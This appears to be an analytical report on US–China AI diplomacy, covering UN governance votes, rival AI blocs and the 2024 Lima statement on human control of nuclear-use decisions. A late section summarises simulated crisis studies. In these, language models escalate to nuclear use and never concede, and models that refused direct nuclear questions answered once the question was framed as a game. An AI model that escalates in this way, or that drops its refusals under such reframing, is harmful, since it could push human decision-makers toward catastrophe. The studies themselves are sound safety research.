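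That restraint lasted about a month. At a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, the United States opposed "any and all multilateral AI governance initiatives", in the words of CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. The panel and Dialogue had their ceremonial launch in New York the next day. There, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called the new resolution a significant step forward (*Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025). He also argued that all countries should participate and make decisions as equals, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025).

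The two governments voted on opposite sides on 12 February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in a recorded vote requested by the United States. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. China voted in favor, as did American allies in Europe and Asia, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday.

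The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and objected to the UN trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century. The panel's founding resolution forbids it to prescribe anything, so she was probably objecting less to its powers than to what the UN might build on it later. China's representative wanted the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue", much as China had wanted in July 2024.

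Eight days later the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). By June a State Department official was slightly more open, seeing value in coordination on "real-world harms". Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) attributes the general American position partly to a fear that adversaries such as Russia and China could shape any global standards.

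### What the first Dialogue produced

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They included more than 60 ministers. The United States had called the meeting an overreach five months earlier but still attended, sending a senior adviser from the White House science office, Katie Strickland, rather than a minister. She spoke mostly about adoption and growth, and argued that companies often understand AI development better than governments do, according to an attendee's notes (Richardson, 2026, *The First UN Global AI Dialogue*). China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke in a session on "Bridging AI Divides", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026).

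The panel presented its first report there. It estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the panel also found that AI agents were taking on longer software tasks every few months, while reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicize the evidence.

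The Dialogue itself produced a co-chairs' summary, which lists four areas of "emerging convergence". According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, these are that AI has great promise and wide-ranging implications, that divides between countries persist, that human rights and especially children need protection, and that no government or company can govern AI alone. Few, if any, governments would dispute the first three, but the Trump administration may well dispute the last.

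Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group of participants to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This helps explain why the summary came out as it did. China's resolution had therefore been closer than the American one to what most governments wanted from the UN. A state concerned mainly about a runaway AI system will have trouble getting that onto the UN's agenda, because most members are worried about having no AI at all.

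### Rival organizations

China has meanwhile been building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at that year's summit of Asia-Pacific economies. On 16 July 2026, nine days after the Dialogue closed, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Cuba and Serbia, and reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Fudan University (2026) reports that seven more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 31 July.

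The organization is to have its headquarters in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes it as independent and following the purposes of the UN Charter. This description is meant to reassure states that see the organization as a competitor to the UN, but it is in some tension with China's insistence that the UN should be the main channel.

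The United States launched its own group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things that AI depends on. By Tanner and colleagues' count, it had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and China's organization within a month, so the two blocs are not entirely separate. China's organization offers states a say in governance and help with development, while Pax Silica offers them a place in a supply chain that the United States wants to keep free of Chinese control.

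### The Paris Call and the Secretary-General's deadline

Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Six countries did, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. These promises were mild, and the US and China had by then agreed on their own incident channel, so they probably declined to sign more because the initiative was French-led than because of its content.

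Two weeks later, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked for much more. He urged that within a year member states develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the framework meant common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and that states should use the panel and the Dialogue to achieve this, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

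Those two bodies are poorly suited to the job because the panel may not prescribe and the Dialogue does not negotiate. The best opportunity is a clause in resolution 79/325 that requires the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to hold consultations among governments on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the result of the consultations feeds into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. That fits the Secretary-General's timetable fairly well, but common understandings on priorities would fall far short of a testing regime. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor would have to complete the plan.

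### How much convergence there was

Only China supported the modest institutions that came next, which suggests that the two governments had not really converged in 2024. By February 2026 the United States was voting against the panel meant to inform the Dialogue, even though the Assembly's list of subjects for it begins with "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, the phrase that American diplomats had worked to establish at the UN.

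The break followed a change of president, not a quarrel with China over the texts, and American allies kept their positions, so it does not prove that the earlier agreement was insincere. The votes do show that Washington's support belonged to one administration. China's support has been steadier, but no UN vote on civilian AI so far has required it to open a laboratory to inspectors, slow down a model's development or accept a rule it disliked. Its steady votes for panels and capacity-building are weak evidence of how it would vote on such requirements.

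The United States was still willing to deal with Beijing despite its votes. The Trump administration rejected global governance in February but agreed to a bilateral incident channel in September. It seems to object less to talking with China than to giving a group of states, including China, a say over American companies. On 23 October 2026, Wang Yi proposed that China and the United States "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" for AI, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The proposal met the same American objection, since Washington had by then agreed to joint discussion but not to global rules.

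## The November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met at Xi's hotel in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, their last meeting before Biden left office. Donald Trump had won the US election eleven days earlier. According to the White House (2024), the two men "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It said they also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI carefully and to develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner".

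The sentence on nuclear weapons is the best-known result of US–China diplomacy on AI, although it does not mention AI. Only its position in the readout connects it to the subject. It follows a sentence about the Geneva talks, the UN resolutions and AI safety, and comes before the sentence about military AI.

### The Chinese versions

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two accounts in English on 17 November. In the first, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), the presidents "stressed" the need for human control instead of affirming it, but the rest of the nuclear sentence is identical to the American one. This account omitted the sentence on military AI and the American phrases about addressing AI's risks and improving its safety, keeping only international cooperation and "AI for good for all". About three and a half hours later, a ministry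 spokesperson issued *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which contains everything missing from the first account, in nearly the same words as the White House version.

The second account shows that Beijing endorsed the line on military AI, though the first account alone could easily suggest that it had refused. The close match also suggests that the two governments had agreed on the wording before the meeting, even though they issued no joint statement. It is unclear why the ministry shortened its main readout. It may have wanted to draw less attention to military AI, or just to make room for the seven lessons about the relationship that Xi had listed for Biden.

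Han and Yang (2024), reporting for the state news agency Xinhua, give the Chinese line as 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定. It can be translated as saying either that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons or that the two countries should uphold a decision to have humans control the weapons' use. The ministry's English follows the first, and both translations keep humans in control. The Chinese line has no verb corresponding to "stressed", so the difference between "stressed" and "affirmed" probably means little.

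The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted that the nuclear line came at the end of the main part of China's readout, and suggested that this might reflect American pressure on a reluctant Beijing. The placement may not mean much, because the spokesperson put the same line ahead of Xi's complaints about Taiwan and export controls. Other evidence of China's reluctance is stronger.

### How later accounts stretched the sentence

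Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), a two-sentence report in English, states that the presidents called for human control "instead of AI". Neither government used those words, but they are a fair reading of the context.

Other descriptions go further. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) says the two leaders agreed not to give AI control of the weapons themselves. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, cites Lima as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in the "authorization or execution" of a launch. The presidents did not mention execution, which comes after the decision. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* describes an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command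 and control altogether.

That last description is the most misleading. Nuclear command and control is the system of people, procedures, sensors and communications that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and carry out an order. The Lima sentence covers only the decision. In an October 2025 paper for RSIS, Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani drew this distinction and noted that both countries had been exploring AI in the wider system. They thought it unrealistic to expect the two to agree on limits there. A reader who believed the newspaper's version might think an AI-assisted early warning radar breaks a promise that neither government made.

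### The American formula

American officials had a broader promise in mind when they first approached Beijing. In July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a working paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It includes a commitment to human control, which the three countries described as consistent with long-standing policy. The Pentagon made a very similar commitment in the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, its public statement of US nuclear policy.

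| | Promise | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, 2022 | "Human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | The decision, and critical steps before and after it |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | The same, for decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons |
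| Biden and Xi, 2024 | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |

The United States had therefore promised more on its own than it later agreed with China. The sentence agreed in Lima did not cancel the earlier American commitments, but it left out "informing and executing", the words that extend those commitments beyond the decision itself.

The Biden administration wanted other nuclear powers to follow. In a June 2023 speech, Sullivan announced that it would seek a global accord barring AI from authorizing nuclear use without a human in the decision loop, according to the Deccan Herald. The administration raised the subject with China before the Woodside summit that November but made no progress. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* blames excessive ambition, since the two governments had apparently held few direct conversations about military AI. They set up no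 formal talks on the nuclear question at Woodside, and Biden's aides said only that Sullivan would keep discussing it with Wang Yi.

### From refusal to agreement

The United States tried again in public on 2 May 2024, twelve days before the Geneva talks. Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said it would welcome a statement by China and Russia like the one it had made with Britain and France. The Edge Malaysia reported that he also suggested a similar statement by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

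China's answer became public on 24 June. Tarun Chhabra, who had led the American delegation in Geneva, said at a conference that autonomous systems should not be "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon" and that China did not agree, according to The Washington Times (2024). The newspaper also reported that Beijing had rejected such limits during the Geneva talks. Accounts of that meeting conflict. The Japan Times had reported that both delegations stressed a shared wish to prevent a nuclear war started by a computer, while VOV World (2024) reported in November that the talks were not believed to have covered the subject. Chhabra's account of China's position deserves the most weight because he attended the talks. It is also compatible with The Japan Times's report, since China could have shared that wish and still refused to commit to limits.

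On 17 July China suspended separate talks with the United States on nuclear arms control. The two governments had met on 6 November 2023, and Washington had proposed another round. Lin Jian, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, said Beijing would "hold off" because of continued American arms sales to Taiwan (Liang, 2024, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*). In June, the United States had announced a possible sale of $300 million in parts for F-16 fighters and approved $360 million in drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area before striking. The State Department replied that tying the talks to the arms sales "undermines strategic stability".

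GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reported that at a summit in Seoul in September 2024, China declined to sign a text on military AI that called for human control over "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. Two months later in Lima, Xi accepted the statement on human control of nuclear decisions.

Reporters in Lima asked Sullivan whether China's position had changed. He would not explain Beijing's thinking and said only, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today" (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Most of the persuasion probably took place between Sullivan and Wang Yi, since they had taken over the question after Woodside and the Geneva delegations never met again.

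### The part that unofficial talks played

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since about 2019. *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026), written by two of the American participants, describes the dialogue as a place to look for overlaps in policy while both governments keep "total deniability". Hass and Edelman say that officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion on a single issue. Both men had served in the US government, so some participants knew how officials would receive the ideas being tested.

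None of this shows that the dialogue produced the Lima sentence, and Hass and Edelman do not claim it did. The idea was already American policy by 2022, so the US government did not need a think tank to suggest it. The dialogue more likely helped by making Chinese experts familiar with the subject before their government had to take a position.

Tsinghua's experts had also been studying AI and nuclear deterrence before the dialogue began. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a 2018 report from the Tsinghua center whose staff later took part in the dialogue. The experts worried that AI would help the United States find mobile missile launchers, on which Chinese and Russian retaliation partly depends. They argued that if a country doubts its missiles would survive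 a first strike, its leaders come under pressure to fire first.

The Lima sentence on human control addressed a fear that American officials had been raising for two years, but not one of China's main worries, that AI could be used to find its launchers. Human control does not remove that danger, because a person can order an attack on launchers that an AI system has found.

### Why China may have held back

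Beijing has not explained either its refusal or its change of mind, so any account of its reasons is partly guesswork. One likely reason for the refusal is that it did not want to discuss its nuclear forces at all. RSIS puts China's stockpile at roughly 600 warheads and growing fast, against about 3,700 for the United States. Kurt Campbell, then the US deputy secretary of state, said in June 2024 that China was avoiding any discussion that might suggest it would limit this expansion. Chinese officials may have worried about what Washington would ask for after a promise on human control, even though that promise would not itself limit the number of warheads.

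China's no-first-use policy, its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, may have contributed too. Beijing treats this pledge as proof of its restraint. The United States considered a similar pledge in its 2022 review and rejected it as too risky. Chinese officials may well have resented being asked to prove their responsibility by a government that would not make the promise they cared about most.

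The policy also affects how much a state gives up by promising human control. A state that intends to fire only after being attacked has less need for a machine's speed, so it gives up little. But a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has some reason to automate its retaliation. The Washington Times notes that the Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, to launch missiles if its leaders were dead or incapacitated. There is no public evidence that China has planned anything similar, but its military may have preferred to keep the option, or at least to leave other states uncertain about it.

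Another obstacle was that Washington's earlier requests asked China to match a Western text. Saalman notes that China has largely withheld support from Western-driven forums on military AI. The American wording also called for human control over "informing" a decision. China has been building early warning radars and satellites, and could not easily have promised this without inviting questions about how they work.

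### Why it may have agreed

Both obstacles were smaller in Lima. The sentence was narrower than the one in Seoul, and it came from two presidents speaking as equals, whereas other governments had drafted the Seoul text. The wording and the setting changed together, so it is impossible to tell which mattered more.

Both governments also officially treated the sentence as part of AI diplomacy, alongside the Geneva talks and the UN resolutions, and neither mentioned a return to arms control consultations. Beijing could therefore accept it without backing down over Taiwan. Campbell had hinted at this possibility in June, when he said that China might talk about AI even while it avoided talking about its arsenal. Sullivan also separated the subjects, telling reporters that arms control concerned the number and location of a country's weapons, while risk reduction meant avoiding mistakes and miscalculation.

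Timing may have helped. Biden was leaving office, so he could not use the agreement to press for more. Xi, about to face a president who had promised much higher tariffs, said in Lima that China was ready to work with the new administration, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). A small agreement on nuclear weapons made China look responsible and required it to give up very little.

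### What the promise cost

The Lima sentence required almost no military concessions from either country. When a reporter asked how imminent the threat was, Sullivan replied, "I don't believe there is an imminent risk of that", and said he was not suggesting that anyone had been about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. The United States had already made a broader promise. In China, authority over nuclear weapons rests with the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. He has spent years consolidating power, and it is hard to imagine him wanting to give this one to a computer. The presidents did not define human control, arrange a way to verify it or schedule further talks on it. This supports MacCarthy and Schonander's view that the two sides had bargained over the occasion and not over policy.

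But Beijing's initial refusal suggests that the promise required it to give up something. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2024), in *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*, reported that the two countries had never made such a declaration before, and NHPR reported that it was China's first. Only the reference to nuclear weapons was new for China, which had told a UN conference in 2021 that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control". Its diplomats had declined to apply that principle to nuclear weapons in May 2024, but in November Xi agreed to apply it to the decision to use them.

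China's concessions were real but small, and probably diplomatic. It gave Washington a success that the US had sought for at least a year, and accepted that AI in nuclear decisions was a fit subject for the two presidents. These concessions show that Beijing could agree to an American request on a sensitive subject while the disputes over chips and Taiwan continued. They are much weaker evidence of whether it would accept a request that required it to change its forces.

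Sullivan mostly described the statement's value as diplomatic. In Lima he called it a basic principle to build on, because "you need to start somewhere". He said the long-term danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in either field. In May 2026 he told the Los Angeles Times that the statement had been "a breaking of the seal that we could actually do something on AI". By that standard, almost any agreement would have counted as progress, and its value would depend on what came next. The two governments held no further official AI talks until 2026. Sullivan could not have promised any, and he answered "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement.

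### Whether either government has repeated it

Neither government has withdrawn the statement, but neither repeated it in the main policy papers that followed. Mennesson and Harjani found that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did not address AI in nuclear command and control. Trump also chose not to carry out a new Nuclear Posture Review, the document in which the Pentagon had made its own promise in 2022. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, also from July 2025, does not mention military uses of AI.

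A better test came in November 2025, when China's State Council Information Office published the white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). It was the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear policy in about 20 years, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025). The white paper reaffirmed no first use. On military AI, Saalman reports, it called for humans to take "ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control. The official English version also used a new term, "human primacy". The white paper did not explicitly apply the principle of human control to nuclear weapons.

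Saalman considers this a return to broader language and a sign that China's posture is open to change. That may be reading too much into the phrase, which closely follows the one from 2021, because the drafters may have reused a standard formula. The commitment is broader than the Lima sentence in one respect, since it covers whole weapons systems and not just one decision, but the word "relevant" lets Beijing choose which systems it means. The drafters did not repeat what Xi had agreed a year earlier, though they easily could have in a document largely about nuclear weapons.

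The nearest thing to a restatement is the understanding on military AI that Bessent reported after the Shenzhen meeting of November 2026.

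## What human control of a nuclear decision rules out and what it permits

In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". That decision is one step in a longer process. Satellites and radars pick up signs of an attack, and officers judge whether the attack is real. Advisers present options to the leader, who chooses. Military staff then send an order with codes that prove it is genuine, and crews fire the weapons. Software could help or replace people at any of these steps, but the leader's choice is the only one the Lima statement clearly covers.

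| Step | What AI could do | Does the Lima sentence forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Pick missile tracks out of satellite and radar data; spot faulty equipment | No |
| Warning assessment | Combine sources and estimate whether an attack is real | No |
| Advice to the leader | Predict the enemy's next move; draft and rank responses | No |
| Decision | Choose whether to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
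| Authentication | Check that an order is genuine and pass it on | Probably not |
| Launch | Fire the weapons after a leader has ordered it | Probably not |

### Warning and advice

In the American early warning system, semi-automated systems already detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the results, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). Two projects would add AI. In 2024 the defense contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile, which should reduce the number of false tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. This newer project would go further than Northrop's software, from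 cleaning up sensor data to interpreting it.

Experts differ on how far AI has entered the nuclear system. In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, although work continued on uses such as cybersecurity for nuclear command. Isabelle Williams was more worried in September, writing in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI is already supporting intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise. Both accounts could be right, because few people would call an intelligence tool bought for conventional wars a nuclear system, but it may also shape what a president hears about a rival's missiles.

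Much less is public about China, which has not described the software it is exploring for its wider command system. Its new radars and satellites will make accurate warning more important. A country that can retaliate only after missiles land will soon recognize a false alarm, because nothing explodes. Early warning lets its leaders fire while the incoming missiles are still in the air. China's no-first-use pledge would not clearly rule this out, since its leaders would believe that the other side had fired first.

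AI could also help advisers sort through thousands of possible strikes and present a few to the leader. Neither government has announced software that does this. The Lima sentence would allow it, as long as the leader made the choice.

### The decision, the order and the launch

Letting a computer decide to use nuclear weapons and give the order would clearly break the agreement. Automatic retaliation is harder to classify. A leader who switched on a system like the Soviet Union's Perimeter during a crisis could claim to have made the decision in advance, with the machine only checking whether the conditions for launch were met. The presidents defined neither "control" nor "decision", so the wording does not settle whether such a system is permitted.

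A government might want such a system as a bargaining tool. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz's earlier survey experiments suggest that threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control over them. By ruling out a decision by machine, the two presidents gave up a possible way to make threats more believable, although there is no public evidence that either wanted to use it.

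After the decision, the military must confirm that the order is real. An American president proves their identity with a code, and launch crews check the order against their own codes. AI could help crews detect forged orders, but it could also help an attacker make more convincing ones. If software misclassified a routine message as a launch order, a crew might fire without any leader having decided to, which would defeat the purpose of the promise. But the presidents did not commit to any safeguard for confirming orders, or to having a person operate the launch controls. US law goes further than the Lima sentence on both points, while China has not published its procedures.

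### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system called Oko reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the system's command center, suspected a false alarm. Soviet protocol required him to pass the warning up the chain of command immediately, but he waited for other evidence. None arrived, because there were no missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

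Petrov's job was to assess warnings, not to decide on nuclear use. A government could give that job to software today without breaking the promise made in Lima. If software had sent the 1983 warning straight to the Kremlin, Soviet leaders would still have controlled the decision, as the Lima promise requires, but they would have had to make it within minutes, based on a false report.

Petrov prevented a possible disaster by distrusting the machine and breaking the rules, which another officer might have followed. His story is popular as proof that a person should always be in the loop, but it supports a narrower conclusion, because a person at the same desk adds much less safety if they have no other source of evidence or aren't allowed to doubt the machine.

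AI might also have helped Petrov. Agahi notes that software can search sensor readings for odd patterns that suggest a malfunction, and can compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. Such software might have recognized the reflected sunlight, but it might also have failed, because developers can train it on missile tests but have no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack. The possible benefit is a good reason not to ban AI from early warning altogether, and may help explain why neither government has offered to.

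### How often an alarm would be real

Even a very accurate warning system can give mostly false alarms. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. The system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years.

Over a million days, there would be about 10 attacks, and the system would detect 9.9 of them on average. It would also give about 100 false alarms. Only 9.9 of roughly 110 alarms would therefore be real, which is about 9%:

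$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.00001 \times 0.99}{0.00001 \times 0.99 + 0.99999 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.09$$

The system rarely makes mistakes, but most of its alarms are false because attacks are even rarer. An officer who knows that it detects 99% of attacks might easily assume that an alarm is 99% likely to be real, when the actual probability is about 9%. Changing one assumption at a time shows which improvements matter.

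| Change to the example | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| The system detects every attack | 9% |
| False alarms are one-tenth as common | 50% |
| A crisis raises the daily chance of attack to 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| A second, fully independent system also gives an alarm | 99.9% |

Better detection makes almost no difference here, but reducing false alarms helps a lot, so Northrop Grumman's project has a sensible aim. A second source helps most, which is why Petrov was right to wait for one. But the second source helps only if the two systems fail for different reasons. If one AI model interprets both the satellite data and the radar data, a single flaw could produce both alarms, and the chance that they are real could fall back towards 9%. A leader who saw both warnings might not know they depended on the same software.

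The crisis row also matters because the same alarm means something very different in a calm week than in the middle of a war over Taiwan, and no sensor measures that difference. Agahi similarly argues that AI may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context to tell whether it is a threat. Human leaders can also misjudge an alarm, since those who wrongly believe an attack is coming will be too quick to believe the alarm.

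### How a leader can decide and still depend on the machine

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and less if a submarine fires it from nearby. After officers detect and assess a launch, the leader may have ten minutes or less to decide. Nobody can re-examine the radar data in that time, so the leader has to rely on the summary they receive.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, makes this dependence worse. An officer who has seen the software give correct answers for years has good reason to trust it, and may have lost practice at judging warnings without it. Rejecting its advice is also a personal risk for the officer, because if the warning is real, the country may lose its chance to retaliate.

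Agahi cites a case from conventional war as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without properly checking the underlying intelligence. On 28 February 2026, a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. It happened during a US-Israeli campaign in which the American military used AI to analyze intelligence and identify possible targets. Militaries hit the wrong buildings long before they had AI, so one strike is not enough to determine how much the software contributed.

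Software can also influence a decision by limiting the choices. If a program reduces thousands of possible responses to three, the leader may never consider one it left out, such as waiting ten more minutes for data from another sensor. Military planners have always narrowed a leader's options too, but the leader can ask them what they rejected and why. A program may not give a reliable answer to that question.

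Too much information could have a similar effect. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that current systems could amplify people's blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. A leader facing hundreds of AI-generated reports would probably want AI to summarize them.

AI could instead give leaders more time. If it cut the assessment of a warning from five minutes to one, the leader would have four more minutes to think. Whether leaders gained that time would depend partly on the rival, since faster analysis might also allow a faster attack. Williams considers human control an insufficient test for this reason, arguing that it is unclear what meaningful control would be if AI has shortened the time for a decision so much that people must rely on AI to keep up.

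### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave when they play the leader. Neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed giving models that role, but the results may offer clues about what models would recommend as advisers. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis scenario and found the models significantly more aggressive. AI has changed a great deal since, so these studies are now mostly of historical interest.

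Payne, of King's College London, ran a more elaborate test in 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident.

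| Model | Crossed the tactical nuclear threshold | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are based on only 14 results per model, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 7% is a single case. GPT-5.2's 14% is two cases, both accidental. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and a wider nuclear campaign in the other, and the simulation raised both to all-out war. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war, on the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. The tactical figures may overstate how often models used tactical nuclear weapons. Payne ranks a strategic threat above a tactical strike, so a model that went straight to the threat would apparently count as having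 crossed the tactical threshold without using a weapon.

Two of the findings bear on how a leader might come to depend on a machine, and the first concerns deadlines. Twelve of the games had one. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold on 17% of the sides it played without a deadline and on all of those it played with one. Payne cautions that each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so other details of those scenarios may account for some of the difference.

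The second finding is that no model made a concession in any game, although the list of actions included eight, from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position. If a model with this tendency drafted the options for a president, the list might not include a compromise, even though the president would still formally make the decision.

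Two later studies appeared in August 2026. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026) tests whether the language of the prompt changes the decision. Nine models saw the same nine rounds of a worsening dispute between two fictional countries and then chose a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 was a nuclear launch. Only the model's country had nuclear weapons, so it could win by launching without facing retaliation. The title indicates that models were less likely to recommend a strike when prompted in Japanese. Several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, but all nine took part when the question was framed as a move in an academic game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to nuclear proliferation and arms control.

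These games cannot show how a real command system would behave. The models in Payne's games were general-purpose products playing against each other, with no generals or allies to object, and their makers have since released stronger ones. A model that treats a crisis as a game may also play to win, and every one of Payne's games ended with a winner, whereas a real nuclear war might have none. A military would presumably train and test its own system for a much narrower job, such as classifying radar tracks, which the games did not test. The games are still a reason to be careful about using a general-purpose model to draft options, because its advice could change with a deadline or the wording of a question.

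### American rules and Chinese statements

Congress wrote a policy on AI and nuclear weapons into law in December 2024, a month after the Lima summit. Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 says that AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards", according to the text in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. The section mentions the functioning of weapons, the validation of communications from commanders, and the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". It therefore covers authentication and launch, which the Lima sentence leaves out.

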